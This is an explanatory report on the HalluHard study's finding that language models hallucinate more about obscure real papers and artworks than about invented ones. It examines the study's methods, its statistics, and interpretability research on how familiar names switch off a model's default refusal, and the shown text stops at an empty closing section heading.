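# Why AI models hallucinate on obscure subjects: the HalluHard finding and its explanations

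## What the HalluHard study says about obscure subjects

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that no source supports. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) reported in *HALLUHARD* that models tended to give wrong answers about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers, and were more likely to decline to answer when the thing in the question did not exist.

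Across the whole set of test questions, real items caused more trouble than made-up ones. In one question, the researchers asked for the DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication online) of "The demographic and serological characteristics of COVID-19 convalescent plasma donors", a real paper that had 6 citations. In another, they asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which sounds like a physics paper but doesn't exist.

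Dongyang Fan, Sebastien Delsad and Nicolas Flammarion work at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, and Maksym Andriushchenko works at research institutes in Tübingen, Germany. They released the paper in February 2026. The comparison of obscure and invented things takes up one short section near the end and uses 350 brief questions. Most of the paper describes HalluHard, a larger benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

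The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. The legal questions come mostly from an existing research collection, the medical ones from clinical guidelines, and the research ones from the abstracts of papers published by 2023. A typical coding question asks for five Scala programming libraries for a particular networking task. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, for a total of three turns. An automated judge, also built on a language model, then splits the answers on law, research and medicine into single claims, looks up the cited sources, reads them in full where it can, and decides whether each claim holds up.

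The study tested models released between August and December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, with a hallucination rate of about 30%. Without search, its rate was about 60%. Both widely reported figures cover the whole benchmark, obscure and familiar subjects together.

### How a model picks up facts

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, software gives the model enormous amounts of text and has it predict each next word. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them individually. If enough sentences link France, capital and Paris, for example, good prediction requires weights that produce "Paris" in the right place. "Knowledge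 in the weights" means whatever a model can state from training alone, without looking anything up.

A fact that appears often in the training text produces more of these small adjustments to the model's weights. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, states that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to the probability of meeting it in the training text. Rare facts therefore produce few adjustments, and those are noisy. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Knowledge of a fact built up through many tiny adjustments, whose effect faded unless the fact appeared again.

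With invented facts, researchers can know exactly how often each one appears in a model's training text. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues wrote 2,048 of them, including one about a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed paraphrases of each fact into the training text at controlled rates, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. With no exposures, the models scored around chance. Accuracy rose with repetition along a roughly logarithmic curve, so early exposures added far more than later ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same dependence for real facts, using estimates of how often each appeared. Accuracy was higher for more frequent facts, and the link grew stronger as training went on.

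Repetition matters most for facts that nothing else predicts. OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two ways of labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs because cats share visible features, but however good it is, it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from a photograph, because birthdays are essentially random. Spelling also follows patterns that a model can learn, and models rarely get it wrong. A paper's DOI is more like a birthday, because the title gives almost no clue to it, so a model has to have memorized the DOI to give it reliably. The research paper behind the post, by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang and also called *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

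Pretraining alone can leave a model knowing general statistics about a group of people but nothing about any individual. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of made-up people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each employer was. They then stopped improving for a while before they began to match the right employer to each name. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, as each person appeared less often.

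When the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data. They were less confident about these people than about people they had seen, so they had some signal of unfamiliarity, but it did not prevent the errors. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but the result makes the HalluHard finding more puzzling, because commercial chatbots often decline questions about things that do not exist.

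Part of the difference comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model on example conversations and reward the responses they prefer. At this stage a model can learn abstention, which means stating that it does not know or cannot verify something instead of answering. It can also learn to guess. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work with Kalai, argues that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a mistake, so even a wrong guess is penalised no more than abstaining.

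Two models can have similar knowledge but abstain at very different rates. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini answered 24% correctly, abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, while its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Fan and colleagues define them as factual claims by a model that have no support in its training or in the documents it was given. This report uses the second definition from here on. The two definitions mostly overlap. They differ when a model faithfully repeats an outdated source, making a claim that is false but supported, or when it makes up a detail that happens to be true.

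The HalluHard definition is hard to apply directly because it requires knowing what was in the training data. The benchmark checks citations instead, and a claim fails if its citation fails. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or its details are wrong. In a content failure, the cited source does not fully support the claim. For instance, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its creators had required answers that do not change over time.

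Under the study's strict standard, a claim with only partial support counts as a failure. The judge once rejected a reference because the model gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645, an error that a human checker had let pass. In a sample of research answers, the judge agreed with human checkers on 97% of references and about 88% of content decisions. That is decent, considering that the two humans agreed with each other on only 92.5% of content decisions.

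On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search had a reference failure rate of 38.6% and a content failure rate of 83.9%. Under the judge's published instructions, the content fails whenever the reference fails, so the larger figure should already include the smaller one. That leaves about 45% of claims where the source was real but did not support what the model attributed to it.

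A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that a test counts as hallucinated, where the outputs can be individual claims or whole responses. For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and check. For coding, they divide the number of responses with at least one hallucination, such as a call to a function that does not exist, by the total number of responses. The headline figures of 30% and 60% are averages across the four subjects, so they combine per-claim and per-response rates.

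OpenAI's SimpleQA error rate uses yet another denominator, all questions, including those the model declined to answer. If only attempted questions count, the newer model's error rate rises from 26% to about 54%, while the older one's barely changes, from 75% to 76%, so most of the newer model's advantage comes from declining more questions.

The questions can be about niche or invented items. A niche item is real but appears rarely in training data. Outsiders can seldom count those appearances, so researchers use substitutes such as citation counts. The HalluHard paper uses fewer than 50 citations for papers in its short-question experiment, and 5 to 30 citations for the obscure half of the benchmark's research questions. Fan and colleagues add that what counts as niche depends on the model, since training data and cut-off dates differ. An invented item, which the HalluHard paper calls "fabricated",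 is one made up for a test, such as a title that belongs to no paper.

### Three statements that reports run together

*New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, The Decoder's news report on the study, has a section headed "Niche knowledge is where models fail most". The section describes the comparison with invented items, then says that niche information appears only in fragments during training, enough to trigger a response but not a correct one. This is a fair popular summary of the paper's general point, but it combines three statements that have very different support.

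Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinate more about niche items than about invented ones. They saw this in their questions on art and on research papers, which used the same templates for niche and invented items.

Most readers will take "fail most" to mean that models hallucinate more about niche items than about famous ones, which is a separate claim. The short-question experiment could not test it because it included no famous items. The main benchmark could have provided the comparison, since half its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but Fan and colleagues do not report separate rates for the two halves. Even those rates would be hard to interpret, because the questions come from the papers' abstracts and need not be about the papers themselves. One example asks how survival analysis, a standard family of statistical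 methods, deals with incomplete observations, which a model could answer well from any textbook.

HalluHard nonetheless concludes that niche facts are one of two settings where hallucinations are "most prevalent". The closest thing to direct evidence in its data is the coding results. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its responses on Python, a very popular language, and in 63.3% of those on Scala, which far fewer people use. Python had the lowest rate of the four languages in 15 of the 17 model configurations. But programming languages differ in more than popularity, and function names are a very different kind of fact from the authorship of a paper. There is better evidence on rare and common facts elsewhere. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates factual recall to model size and topic frequency, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites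 earlier findings that the gap between common and rare knowledge persists in larger models.

Fan and colleagues hypothesise that training leaves traces of niche items in a model and that these traces prompt it to answer. They did not look inside the models or vary how often an item appeared in training, so their experiment shows a difference in behaviour but does not establish its cause.

Kalai and his co-authors hold that models guess because training and tests reward guessing. Fan and colleagues draw on that account to hypothesize that partial familiarity with an item triggers an answer, because a guess based on some trace of the item has a chance of being right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that large models have stored most rare facts but often fail to recall them. The evidence is disputed on whether errors rise steadily as a subject becomes rarer, whether models really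 do decline questions about invented items, and whether newer models and web search eliminate the problem.

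## How the study compared obscure items with invented ones

Fan and colleagues were unsure why hallucination rates on the main benchmark were high. Models might readily make things up, or the questions might require niche details that hardly any model could give precisely. The benchmark also barely measures abstention, because its software collects claims that come with a citation and skips expressions of uncertainty, so a model that declines to answer contributes fewer claims. The researchers therefore put together 350 short questions that a model could either answer in a few words or decline.

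### Seven groups of 50 questions

The questions cover five subjects. Arts and research each have two groups of questions, one about niche items and one about invented items. Geography, history and science each have a single group that mixes what Fan and colleagues call "extremely obscure or fabricated facts".

| Group (50 questions each) | Items | Example of what a question asks for |
|---|---|---|
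| Research, niche | Papers with fewer than 50 citations | The DOI of a paper on COVID-19 plasma donors |
| Research, invented | Titles that belong to no paper | The authors of "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" |
| Arts, niche | Works by lesser-known artists in local galleries | The dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar |
| Arts, invented | Artworks that do not exist | The gallery that represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte |
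| Geography | Obscure and invented, mixed | The elevation of Mount Everbriar and the country that claims it |
| History | Obscure and invented, mixed | The municipal archivist of Port-Lys in 1564 and an inventory number from his catalogue |
| Science | Obscure and invented, mixed | The amino acid sequence of the protein Translocase-Z and its known inhibitors |

The arts and research questions come from templates, which are fixed sentences with a gap for a title. The five research templates ask for a paper's authors, their institution, the year of publication, the journal and the DOI. The five art templates ask for the artist, the year, the medium, the museum department that houses the work, and its culture or period. Niche and invented titles go into the same templates, so according to the researchers, only the type of knowledge varies. If all the DOI questions had been about real papers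 and all the author questions about invented ones, the questions themselves could have caused a difference in the results.

The published art examples don't fit this description. No art template asks for dimensions or a gallery, and the niche example asks for something different from the invented one. Both examples also name the artist, while the templates supply only a title. That could matter, since a model might recognise a real painter's name without knowing anything about the painting. The templates seem better suited to a large museum's catalogue than to a local gallery, where paintings have no museum department. Perhaps the researchers changed the art questions and the appendix kept parts of both versions. The paper doesn't make clear which art questions the models received, and the research questions are the more reliable half of the comparison.

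Both research examples match their templates, but Fan and colleagues do not report how often they used each template in each group, or whether they asked one question or all five about each title.

The geography, history and science questions can't be used for this comparison, because the paper does not report separate results for the obscure and invented ones. Mount Everbriar and Translocase-Z do not exist, but the Port-Lys example is labelled only as an obscure or fabricated detail.

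### The results

Fan and colleagues present the results in a chart and give no percentages in the text. The chart, which The Decoder reproduces, shows abstention in the top panel and hallucination in the bottom one. The researchers describe a "pronounced gap" between niche and invented items in both arts and research.

HalluHard also found that models abstained far more often on short questions than on the main benchmark, which calls for long, open-ended answers. GPT-5.2 abstained more with its thinking mode on, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

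The finding is worded more strongly in the paper's heading and on the project's web page than in the paper's text. The text says that models are "more likely to abstain" when an item is invented, which is a comparison with niche items. The bold heading above it says that models struggle with niche facts and "not fabricated ones". HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the project's public web page, says that models "abstain on completely fabricated items", as if they always did. For example, a model that declined 30% of questions about niche items and 60% of questions about invented items would fit the sentence in the text, but it would still make up answers to 40% of the questions about invented items.

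Fan and colleagues also conclude that hallucination does not seem to depend on the subject, which is harder to accept. If the history questions were mostly about real but obscure facts and the geography questions mostly about invented places, that alone could create a difference between the two subjects or hide a real one. The questions also vary in form, because the geography, history and science examples each ask for two things while each template asks for one.

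### Why models can hallucinate more on questions they sometimes get right

A model can answer a question about a niche item correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. If the item is invented, any specific answer is wrong, so only the last two outcomes are possible. The hallucination rates of the two groups therefore measure slightly different things.

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 50 questions about niche items and 50 about invented ones. It declines 15 of the niche questions, gets 10 right and gets 25 wrong. It declines 35 of the questions about invented items and answers the other 15, all wrongly. Its hallucination rate across all questions is 50% for niche items and 30% for invented ones. If only attempted questions count, the rate is about 71% for niche items (25 of 35) and 100% for invented ones (15 of 15).

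The general relation is

hallucination rate = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong.

For invented items, 100% of attempted answers are hallucinated. The share is usually lower for niche items because some attempts succeed, so the overall hallucination rate can be higher for niche items only if models attempted a larger share of them. In this respect the finding is stronger than it looks, because models hallucinated more on the niche questions despite having some chance of getting them right.

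It also means the result is mainly about when models answer rather than decline. It gives no reason to trust an answer about an invented paper more than one about an obscure paper, since any list of authors for a paper that doesn't exist is wrong.

The abstention panel shows the difference between the groups better, because a model can decline a question whether or not a correct answer exists. Declining is the right response to an invented question, but declining a niche question avoids an error while also withholding a fact the model may have been able to supply.

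### Other reasons the two groups might differ

Invented titles may sound made up. "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" strings together fashionable terms from physics, while the real paper about plasma donors has a long, plain title and a subtitle about criteria for choosing donors. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" and "Mount Everbriar" could come from a fantasy novel. A model that picked up on this style could decline the question without being able to tell which papers or paintings exist.

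Fan and colleagues do not explain how they produced the invented titles, or whether they matched them to the real ones in length, topic and style. If they used a language model to write them, as they did for the benchmark's research and medical questions, the titles might share patterns that other language models easily recognise. One could test this by taking real titles with few citations, changing a word or two in each until no paper matched, and checking that human readers could not tell the real titles from the altered ones. If models still declined to answer questions about the altered titles more often, style would be a poor explanation.

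The paper's main text also does not describe how answers to the short questions were graded. The appendix prints the judge's instructions for legal claims and computer code, but not for these questions. Some likely responses would be hard to classify. A model might say that the plasma donor paper does not exist, which is false, but a grader could easily count that as an abstention. It might name a probable author and add that it can't verify the name. It might list three of five authors correctly, or give the year of the preprint instead of the journal version.

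Several of these cases can only arise with real items. An author list, for example, can be partly correct only if the paper exists. If the graders were strict about partly correct answers, as the judge in the main benchmark is, they would have raised the hallucination rate on niche items but not on invented ones. Art questions may also be ambiguous if they give only a title, because different artists often use the same one. A model could then describe a real work correctly and still fail because the question was about another.

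The groups are also small. The margin of error on a percentage is widest when the true rate is 50%. For 50 questions, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it comes to

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way. So if a model hallucinated on 25 of the 50 questions, its rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 64%. A comparison of two groups carries the uncertainty of both, and the margin on the gap between them is about 20 points. Pooling arts and research would bring it back to about 14.

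These figures assume 50 independent questions. If the researchers instead used each of ten titles in all five templates, a model's responses about the same title would probably be similar. In the extreme case, if a model treated all five questions about a title alike, the group would have only ten independent observations and the margin for a single rate would be about 31 points.

Testing more models does not solve this, because every model got the same titles and would have benefited if the 50 invented ones happened to be unusually easy to spot. It is reassuring that the gap appears in both arts and research, which used different items. The researchers call the gap pronounced, so it may well be larger than the margin of error. But they give no margins or statistical tests in the text, so readers have to judge by eye from the chart.

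### The missing comparison with famous items

Without famous items, the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of the questions themselves.

A model has to memorize DOIs, so it could well get one wrong even for a paper with 10,000 citations. If so, an error on the plasma donor paper's DOI would have more to do with the difficulty of DOIs than with the paper's obscurity. Other templates ask for details that a model can guess. A title that mentions COVID-19 plasma donors suggests publication in 2020 or soon after, so a model that had never seen the paper would still have a good chance of guessing the year. The topic also narrows the list of likely journals. Scores on the niche questions therefore reflect both memory and inference, in proportions that depend on how many questions came from each template.

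Fifty questions about papers with thousands of citations, in the same five templates, would have separated these effects. If models gave the wrong DOI equally often for famous and niche papers but named the famous papers' authors much more accurately, rarity would explain the author errors and the nature of DOIs would explain the DOI errors. Results for each template would also have helped, although an even split would leave only ten questions per template in each group.

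The definition of "niche" is loose too. Fan and colleagues say they chose artworks and papers because they could quantify how common knowledge of them is, but they give no number for the artworks, only a description of local galleries and lesser-known artists. For papers, the experiment sets a maximum of 50 citations but no minimum, so it could include papers that nobody has cited. This range also differs from the main benchmark's. A paper with 40 citations is niche in the experiment but belongs to neither half of the benchmark's research questions.

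Publication dates cause another mismatch. For the main benchmark, the researchers chose papers published by 2023 so that they would be in the models' training data, but they state no such limit for the short questions. The models' known training cut-offs run from May 2024 to August 2025. Any niche paper published after a model's cut-off would be as unfamiliar to that model as an invented one, which would reduce the contrast between the two groups.

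The famous papers in the main benchmark could have supplied part of the missing comparison. To limit costs, the researchers judged a sample of 100 research questions per model, with three responses to each question and up to five claims from each response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. If the sample kept the benchmark's even split between famous and obscure papers, each half would contain about 50 conversations and up to about 750 claims, which is a reasonable amount of data.

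The comparison would be less precise than one based on 750 independent claims, because claims from the same conversation are related. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first response to a research question appeared again in later responses. Follow-up questions can also lead the conversation away from the original paper's topic, so rates for the first response alone would stay closest to it.

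HalluHard's project page doesn't give separate rates for the two halves either. According to an EPFL showcase, Fan and colleagues' public code includes scripts for generating responses, judging them and producing reports, so another group could run the comparison.

Comparing the two halves might not reveal much, however, because the overall rates are so high. Without web search, hallucination rates on the research questions ran from 75.3% for GPT-5.2 with thinking to 96.9% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Thirteen of the 15 configurations without search were at 84% or above. Neither half's rate can exceed 100%, so a high average limits the gap between them. If both halves contribute the same number of claims and the average is *m* percent, the gap can be at most 2 × (100 − *m*) percentage points.

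For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the obscure and famous halves can be at most about 6 points, because even if every claim in the obscure half failed, about 94% of those in the famous half would have failed too. The limit is 20 points at an average failure rate of 90%, and 32 for Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate is 84.0%. Only GPT-5.2 has much higher limits, about 41 points without thinking and 49 with it. The real gaps would almost certainly be smaller than these limits, so rarity could have a sizeable effect on what models know and still barely show up in the totals.

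### How the judge reaches its verdicts

The rates are so high partly because the judge is strict. It works in stages, mostly using the language model GPT-5-mini. For each claim it runs up to five rounds of web search. Each round returns five candidate sources, of which the judge usually opens no more than two web pages and one PDF. From the full text it keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. If it still can't reach a verdict, it passes the claim to a language model that can search the web.

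The judge then gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. A claim passes on content only if the source fully supports it. In one case, a model cited the psychologist Carol Dweck's 2006 book for advice on helping students who struggle with physics. The judge accepted that the book presents struggle as a chance to learn, but failed the claim because the model had added sample questions for the teacher that were not in the book, such as whether the student could draw a diagram. Fan and colleagues list this as a mistake by the judge. The judge also sometimes accepts claims it should fail. In a trademark case about the product name "Fish-Fri", it accepted a general rule about puns that a human annotator could not find in the court's opinion.

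To test the judge, two postgraduate students extracted and checked more than 120 claims from ten research responses. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. The judge's agreement rates of 97.0% on references and 87.9% on content come from this sample. The judge found every claim the students had found, plus three that both had missed.

Ten responses is a small sample, and 87.9% agreement on roughly 120 claims means about 15 disagreements. Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's accuracy. If the students failed most of the claims, as the judge did on the research questions overall, even a judge that automatically failed every claim would have agreed with them most of the time. The paper does not report how many claims the students failed, so the 87.9% is hard to interpret. In a further check on 100 legal claims, an annotator agreed with the judge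 on 94% of references and 86% of content. The annotator was asked to confirm or reject the judge's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

The reference verdict looks more useful than the combined rate for comparing famous papers with obscure ones. Without search, 28.1% of the references from GPT-5.2 with thinking failed, which is high enough for a difference between the two halves to show. The reference verdict also checks much the same details as the short research questions, because a correct citation requires the right authors, year and journal.

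The judge fails a reference when it can't verify it. In the legal check, its mistakes on references were most often caused by web searches that hadn't returned enough evidence. For example, it rejected a genuine 2003 decision by a US appeals court because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. Obscure papers probably leave fewer traces online, so the judge may wrongly reject genuine references to them more often than genuine references to famous ones. Anyone who published rates for the two halves would need to check a sample of the failed references by hand.

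## The view that partial familiarity triggers an answer

Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap between niche and invented items comes from the training data, where invented items have "no consistent footprint" but niche items often have "some traces". A question about a niche item then puts the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone". The item appeared in the training data often enough for the model to attempt an answer but too rarely for it to get the answer right, and a guess has some chance of being correct.

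The paper states this hypothesis in two sentences, and its experiment did not test it. The word "fragments" is The Decoder's paraphrase, and it makes the idea sound more definite than it is. A trace could be a title in a reference list, a title listed with only two of the five authors, or a painter's name in an unrelated article.

The hypothesis holds only if a few mentions in training change how a model processes an item's name, and that change makes the model less likely to abstain. The model must also have failed to learn the facts about the item, or learned them too weakly to recall them correctly. The link between a familiar name and a lower chance of abstaining has the best support, because researchers have been able to look for it inside models.

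### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of Claude. Its basic units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a first name. They used the readable model to sketch which features strengthen or weaken which others, then tested the sketch by turning features up or down in Claude itself.

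One test used Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. Without the usual chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. In the chat format, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activate this group, so the model tends to decline by default. Another group of features, which responds to unfamiliar names, also makes declining more likely.

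When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features tied to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down for the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

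This is close to what the middle-zone hypothesis requires. In this account, whether the model answers or declines depends on a signal that usually accompanies knowledge, but the signal can be on even when the model lacks the requested fact.

### Asking for a paper by Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the model had the familiarity signal but not the fact. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he did not co-write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model said it could not confidently name one.

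None of the known-answer features from the earlier tests were active for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers made the model invent a paper for Batson by turning these features up, and made it decline the question about Karpathy by turning them down far enough. They could therefore make the model hallucinate or abstain without adding or removing any fact about either man's publications.

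*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. For instance, a model asked who directed a film may name a better-known director. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer did. Once a model attempts an answer, it may therefore draw on whatever is common in the surrounding topic.

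But Karpathy is a poor example of a niche item, because he is famous in his field and the model failed on a specific fact about him. Batson is much closer to a researcher whose papers are rarely cited, and the model correctly declined to answer about him. If partial familiarity explains HalluHard's result, then niche papers must produce a stronger recognition signal than Batson's name did, and the study gives no reason to expect that.

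The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. To get interesting effects, the researchers generally had to push features well beyond their activity on the original prompts, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

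### Features for known and unknown names

Earlier work had found similar features in models whose weights are public. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They asked each model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

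The researchers then searched for features that were active on one group and silent on the other. They scored each candidate by

separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it,

and used the reverse for known entities. The best features worked across all four types of entity. One responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart responded to the correct names.

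To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer some of them, and nearly all of them when the researchers boosted the unknown-entity feature. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Boosting the known-entity feature made the model hallucinate about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it declined to discuss without the boost. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

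The researchers found the features in the base models, before any chat training. This suggests that chat training teaches models to decline to answer by building on a distinction they already learned in pretraining. The features also affect recall. Some parts of the model retrieve facts about a name through attention, which draws information from the place where the name appears. Boosting the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name, even for known entities.

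Two details limit how far this evidence applies to partly familiar entities. The unknown entities in the dataset were real, since they came from Wikidata, and they produced the same "unknown" signal as misspelt and made-up names. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded the entities the hypothesis concerns, those that fell between known and unknown.

In a later audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) also question how much these features matter without boosting. They reproduced the original effect in the smaller Gemma model, where strong boosting raised abstention on unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But setting the unknown-entity feature to a high value that still occurs on ordinary questions raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. The same edit at a value beyond the natural range raised it by 12 points.

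Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the average difference in a model's whole internal state between known and unknown entities. In the test most relevant to the middle zone, they imitated false familiarity by giving an unknown entity the value that a known one would produce. This removed 61% of the difference in abstention rates between unknown and known entities in Gemma (about 17 percentage points), but only 7% in Llama (about 3 points). So a level of familiarity that occurs naturally can make a model answer when it would have declined, but in Llama something else kept most of the abstentions in place. The Llama figure could understate the signal's role, because Che and Li edited only one position in the text and other parts of the model may have compensated.

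*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a gap between detecting fake entities and controlling behaviour in four models with 1 to 9 billion weights. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity separated fake from real entities perfectly, but pushing activity along the direction that separated them barely changed behaviour and made fabrication worse. A different direction controlled refusal but was only a weak detector of fakes. The gap was present before chat training. A model can therefore carry the information that a name is fake without that information controlling whether it answers.

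### Whether obscure items look familiar inside a model

The hypothesis also requires niche items to look more familiar than invented ones inside a model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this in four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four subjects: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka took the measurements just before the model began its answer.

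Brzezinka scored how well internal activity separated the groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.95 to 1.00 for separating famous names from invented ones, and 0.96 to 1.00 for separating famous names from obscure real ones. Obscure names were therefore about as distinct from famous names as invented names were. A middle zone may still exist, but these scores suggest that many real people and villages are near its lower edge.

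In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) studied the range in between, sorting 1,200 real Polish entities into ten groups by their page views on Polish Wikipedia and adding 240 invented ones. In each of twelve models, a simple classifier learned to tell the most popular entities from the invented ones. Its scores for the other entities showed how familiar they looked to the model.

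In the largest Bielik model, the score rose with popularity across the whole range, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is the expected pattern if more exposure leaves stronger traces. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, which are not focused on Polish, the score separated real entities from invented ones but hardly changed with popularity, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.11. A score that is nearly the same for a village and a capital city is hard to interpret as a measure of accumulated exposure. It could partly reflect other differences between invented and real names, although Brzezinka matched the names for length and checked that the invented entities did not exist.

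The PLLuM models, which are existing models trained further on Polish text, come closest to an experiment on exposure. Further training in the relevant language seems to have strengthened the correlation between the internal signal and an entity's popularity, which rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. However, even the least popular entities had a Wikipedia article, so the study does not show how few mentions are enough to affect the signal.

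### How recognition can come before facts

A model could recognise an item without knowing much about it if it learned to recognise items and learned facts about them at different speeds. The artificial biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues make it possible to observe this. While their models' accuracy plateaued, the models were still developing the mechanisms for looking up facts.

That machinery works in stages. An early layer of the model combines the parts of a name, such as "James", "Frida" and "Zhu", into a single representation, which later layers use to look up stored facts. A final stage selects the fact needed to complete the sentence, such as a birthplace. The part that combines names appeared within the first few hundred of 16,000 training steps, while the part that retrieves facts developed during the plateau.

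To check that this was the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model past the plateau and saved its attention patterns, which determine where each stage gets its information. When they restarted training from the original weights and supplied those patterns, the plateau disappeared. So the models had to learn how to look people up before they could store facts about them efficiently.

This shows that models learn the general skill of reading names early. The middle zone requires a model to recognise a particular person before learning that person's employer, which this result does not establish. The study's nearest evidence of individual recognition, lower confidence about unseen people, appeared at the same time as the model learned the facts. Zucchet and colleagues also warn that the very early name-gathering may be specific to their setup.

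Another of their experiments better illustrates partial knowledge. They trained a model on 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. Based on the published settings, it should have read about 89 biographies of each frequent person and 11 of each of the others. It learned the frequent group well but got only about half of the details right for the others. The researchers do not report how confident the model was in its wrong answers about the less frequent group.

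Comparing models of different sizes gives more direct evidence that a model can recognize a name without reliably knowing facts about the person. Brzezinka found that even the smallest Bielik model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But when asked to describe each of the 42 famous athletes five times, it was not correct all five times for any of them. The largest model was correct all five times for 19. Under more lenient grading, the smallest model managed this for 6 athletes and the largest for 33.

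A plausible reason for this is that a person's name recurs throughout an article, while their birthplace may appear only once. Fan and colleagues similarly hypothesise that models cite real papers for claims the papers do not support because titles appear often online, while the details of a paper's content mostly appear only in its full text.

This reasoning fits long answers better than the short questions that gave rise to the middle-zone hypothesis. Reference lists normally print most of the details those questions ask for beside the title, so training data that includes a paper's title will usually include its authors too. Explaining wrong author lists therefore requires a further assumption, that recognising a title is easier than reproducing a list of names. That is reasonable, since recognition needs only a rough match while a correct answer needs every name, but none of these experiments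 measured it for papers.

### What the hypothesis predicts

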